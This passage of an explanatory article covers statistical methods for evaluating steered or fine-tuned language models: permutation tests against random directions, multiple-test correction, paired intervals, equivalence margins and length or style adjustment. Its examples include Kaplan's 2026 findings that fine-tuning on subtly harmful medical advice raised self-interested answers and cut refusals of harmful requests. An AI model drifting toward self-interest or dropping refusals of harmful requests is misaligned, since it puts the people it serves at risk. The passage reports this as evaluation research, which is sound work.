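The team can report the same result as adjusted p-values. It multiplies the sorted values by 3, 2 and 1, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. This gives .03 for legalism, .30 for structure and .32 for caution.

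Legalism passed only because no random direction matched the target. A single match would have raised the p-value to .02 and the adjusted value to .06, which is too high to pass. With fewer than 59 random directions, no result could have passed, however large the effect. With 999, legalism would still have passed if as many as 15 had matched the target.

The rank formula needs the added 1 to prevent p-values of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave it out, and that the resulting zeros are especially dangerous in corrections for multiple tests. Without it, legalism would have had a p-value of 0/99, and multiplying by three to correct for multiple tests would have left it at zero.

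The correction also has to cover every test the team planned. Dropping structure after seeing it fail would lower legalism's adjusted p-value to .02, but only because the team had chosen its tests to suit the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows a better way to narrow the list. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for changes in unrelated behaviour. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions, the overall score did not move but two dimensions shifted clearly, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results. On one of them, self-interest, the share of aligned answers fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and by 12 on the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a dimension because its first result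 was large.

### A paired interval over the prompts

The rank test doesn't say how precisely the team has measured the rise of 0.46 in legalism. For that, the team subtracts the untreated answer's score from the target answer's score on each prompt. If the 60 differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, then

standard error = 0.9/√60 = .116

95% interval = 0.46 ± 1.96 × .116, or about 0.23 to 0.69.

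Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. Questions about deposits get higher legalism scores than questions about loft ladders in both conditions, and subtracting within each prompt removes this variation. Suppose the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of 1.1 and correlate at .67 across prompts. If the team ignored the pairing, its standard error would be .20 and its interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.85.

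The calculation has to treat each prompt, not each rating, as one observation. Suppose three raters had scored every answer, giving 180 differences. Dividing 0.9 by √180 would reduce the standard error to 0.067 and narrow the interval to 0.33–0.59. But if the model happened to write an unusually legalistic answer about a late parcel, all three raters would give it a high score, and one accident would count three times. The team should average the ratings of each answer first, then use the 60 resulting differences. Miller gives the same advice for repeated answers to one question.

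Prompts can also be related. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Kaplan used six wordings of each self-interest question, written by another model, and treated the question, not the wording, as the unit. If the invented team's 60 prompts covered 20 topics with three prompts each, and differences within a topic correlated at .3, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 2 × .3 = 1.6, and the interval for legalism would widen to about 0.17 to 0.75.

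Adding prompts is the surest way to narrow the interval. Generating several answers to each prompt also helps, but it reduces only the noise from the model's random sampling. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the smallest achievable variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

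Kaplan also tested whether the intervals were reliable. Every version of each model answered all the questions twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance. The invented team could run the same check with a second set of 60 untreated answers. Kaplan found that the judge model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in a comparison, so adding questions would have improved precision far more than finding a better judge.

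The interval estimates how much this vector would raise legalism on similar prompts, treating the prompts as a sample and the direction as fixed. The rank test compares the vector with a sample of random directions on the same fixed prompts, to test whether a random direction would often raise legalism as much.

The caution scores show why the team needs both the interval and the ranking. If the differences in caution have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50 and excludes zero. The target very probably makes this model's advice more cautious, but so do many random directions. With 1,000 prompts, the interval would be much narrower, but the target would probably stay near the middle of the ranking.

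### What the three results mean

On raw text, the structure score rose by 1.20 points, the largest change in the evaluation. With the formatting stripped, it rose by only 0.20 points, which 14 random directions matched. The apparent gain in structure was therefore mostly formatting. The team did not score structure on the raw text of the random controls, so these scores don't show whether the target is unusual in adding formatting. The team could find out by using a program to count headings and bullets in all 101 conditions.

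A third of the rise in caution also disappeared when the team removed the formatting. The team can't attribute the remaining 0.30 to anything about solicitors, because nearly a third of the random directions moved the stripped score at least as far as the target did. The average random direction moved it by 0.21, so the target's advantage was 0.09. If the random directions' averages have a standard deviation of 0.18, that advantage is half a standard deviation.

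Kaplan's results show the same split for fine-tuning. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, refused 87.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 78.6% after training on correct medical advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. Training on harmful advice therefore lowered the refusal rate by 16.3 points relative to training on correct advice. The full fall of 24.8 points from the original model also includes the 8.5 points lost after training on correct advice.

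Legalism rose almost as much on stripped text as on raw text, and no random direction produced as large a rise. The team can therefore keep half of its original claim and say that the rise is specific to this direction, relative to random vectors of the same length.

Unlike the 99 random vectors, the target has a meaning, so controls built from unrelated contrasts could still overturn the legalism result. Suppose the team builds nine vectors from other contrasts, such as formal against casual emails or long against short recipes, and three of them raise legalism by at least 0.46. The p-value against these controls would be (1 + 3)/10 = .40, and the team would have to drop the claim that the contrast between solicitors and friends was responsible. If only the formal-email vector matched the target's effect, the target might represent formality, with legal language as a by-product. If none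 of the nine matched it, the p-value would be .10, encouraging but not conclusive.

### What each pattern allows a team to claim

| Pattern | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The score rises on raw and stripped text, and beats the random directions | The direction shifts this quality more than random vectors of the same length do |
| The same, and the target also beats enough unrelated contrasts | The shift is specific to what this contrast captures |
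| The target beats random vectors but not unrelated contrasts | Directions built from real text can shift this quality, and this one is not special |
| The score rises on raw text, and most of the rise disappears on stripped text | Steering changed the layout, and the layout raised the score |
| The interval on stripped text excludes zero, but many random directions match the target | Steering at this strength shifts the quality, with no evidence that the direction's content matters |
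| The target is close to the untreated baseline, while the random directions moved the score | The direction differs from random ones, but may not change the model's ordinary behaviour |
| The interval includes zero and extends beyond the equivalence margin | No detectable shift; the team should state how large a shift it could have missed |
| The 90% interval lies wholly within a margin set in advance | Any average shift on prompts like these is too small to matter |
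| Fluency falls sharply along with the other changes | Steering damaged the text, and the other scores are hard to interpret |

### When "no detectable shift" means no shift

A non-significant result can mean that the intervention had no effect or that the evaluation was too small to detect one. In Kaplan's study, fine-tuning on correct advice lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8.5 points, a difference that was not significant. But that part of the test had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only differences of at least 11 points, so the result does not prove that harmless fine-tuning leaves refusals unchanged.

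Kaplan therefore reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for an 80% chance of reaching it). For the invented legalism comparison with the untreated baseline, the standard error is .116, so the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × .116 = 0.33 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many prompts.

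To claim that nothing important changed, the team needs an equivalence margin, the largest shift it would consider too small to matter. It might choose 0.25 points, the shift that would result if one answer in four rose by a point. The team can claim equivalence if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.25 and +0.25. It uses a 90% interval because it tests two claims, that the shift is above −0.25 and that it is below +0.25, each at the 5% level.

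Suppose the structure differences on stripped text have a standard deviation of 0.9. The 90% interval then runs from about 0.01 to 0.39. It extends past 0.25, so the team can't conclude that structure stayed the same once the formatting was gone. Sixty prompts were also too few to show this reliably, since a direction with no effect on structure would pass the test only about 39% of the time. With 120 prompts, it would pass about 84% of the time.

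The team should set the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always choose one wide enough to cover them. Kaplan used 5 percentage points as a reference but says that this figure was not fixed before the measurements.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the set-up that the team tested. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's drift on self-interest with step-by-step reasoning switched on was −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), well within Kaplan's 5-point reference. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

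### Adjusting for length and style

Stripped answers can still differ in length, which may affect their scores. Suppose the target's answers average 210 words and the untreated ones 150. A regression can estimate what the scores would have been if the lengths had been equal.

A well-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the judge's preferences as

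P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Before this adjustment, the win rate of a version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether its prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

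The adjustment also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from .94 to .98. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, and it adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024. Its rankings use a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strength. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added terms for length, headings, bold type and lists, and length had the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

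The practice has since spread. Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as part of the current method, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emoji and emotional tone to Arena's list of features.

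Deciding what to adjust for still takes judgement. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its search ranking to the unadjusted method by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, it added terms for two new biases, one of which favoured the model shown on the left.

Li and colleagues call length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, so failing to adjust for it can create a false effect. A mediator is a step by which the treatment produces its effect. A steering experiment uses the same prompts in both conditions and changes only the vector, so steering causes any systematic difference in length. Length is therefore a mediator, and adjusting for it can remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

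Suppose a regression finds that every extra 100 words goes with 0.50 more points of legalism. The target's 60 extra words would account for 0.30 of the 0.46-point rise, leaving 0.16. But if those 60 words are a paragraph about the tenant's legal rights, adjusting for length removes legalism that steering added. The adjusted figure can be useful as an estimate of how much legalism would have risen if steering had not lengthened the answers, but it is not the total effect of steering.

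Even as an answer to that narrower question, 0.16 may be wrong. An untreated answer of 210 words is long for a reason other than steering, perhaps because the question has several parts, so it is not comparable with a steered answer of the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the Arena's data. Working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then treat some of the quality as style. They hoped to test this with randomised trials of length and formatting.

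Dubois and colleagues showed that adjusting for length can badly inflate a win rate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, which is suitably low for mostly useless answers. The length-adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and then removed the effect of shortness. Their final method penalises large length effects, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

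An experiment gives better evidence than a regression. The team can ask the untreated model for answers of about 210 words and score them for legalism. If these answers score only 0.05 points higher than the usual untreated ones, length alone explains little of the 0.46. The team can also check the answers it already has from the random directions, since some of those directions will also have lengthened the model's advice. If the team still wants a regression, it should choose the features beforehand and publish the adjusted result next to the unadjusted one. It should not adjust legalism for caution, because steering may have changed both.

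### What to publish

The statistics in this kind of evaluation are not new. *evalci* (2026) notes that every routine in its software library for paired, clustered and corrected comparisons is decades old, but that researchers still tend to report evaluation results without error bars. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". A team therefore can't assume that readers will know which conventions it followed.

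| What to disclose | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt, reasoning setting, layer, strength and sampling settings | Whether they can reproduce the answers |
| The target vector, how the team built it, and every random vector or its seed | Whether the controls were a fair match |
| All prompts and answers, raw and stripped, labelled by condition | Whether the scores fit the text |
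| The rubric, judge prompt, judge version and exclusions, with dates | Whether the team changed the rules after seeing results |
| Who was blinded and how, and rater agreement in each condition | Whether the raters could have favoured the target |
| Every score, by prompt, rater and condition | Whether the intervals are right, including for related prompts |
| The average for every random direction on every dimension | Whether the ranking is right, and how close the nearest control came |
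| Every test the team ran, with p-values before and after correction, and any equivalence margins | Whether it reported only the favourable ones |

For each comparison, Miller suggests reporting the difference, its standard error, the 95% interval, the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the number of questions and of groups of related questions. For the invented evaluation, the entry for legalism would be: "stripped text, target minus untreated +0.46 (standard error .116), 95% interval 0.23 to 0.69, correlation .67, 60 prompts, matched by 0 of 99 random directions of equal length, p = .01, Holm-adjusted p = .03". The entries for structure and caution should be just as complete, even though those results were less favourable.

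The team should also disclose weaknesses that only it can know about. Kaplan measured some of the fine-tuned models on different servers from the reference model, and found that readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Kaplan therefore warned readers not to treat differences of that size as drift. Without that warning, a reader could easily have mistaken a 2-point change for a small real effect.

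Publishing the analysis code lets others test choices that a written description leaves out. LMArena published the code for its rankings, including the style-controlled ones, as *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can refit them on the released votes with different style features. The 6,060 answers in the invented evaluation and their scores would take up only a few megabytes, so the team has little reason to publish only averages.
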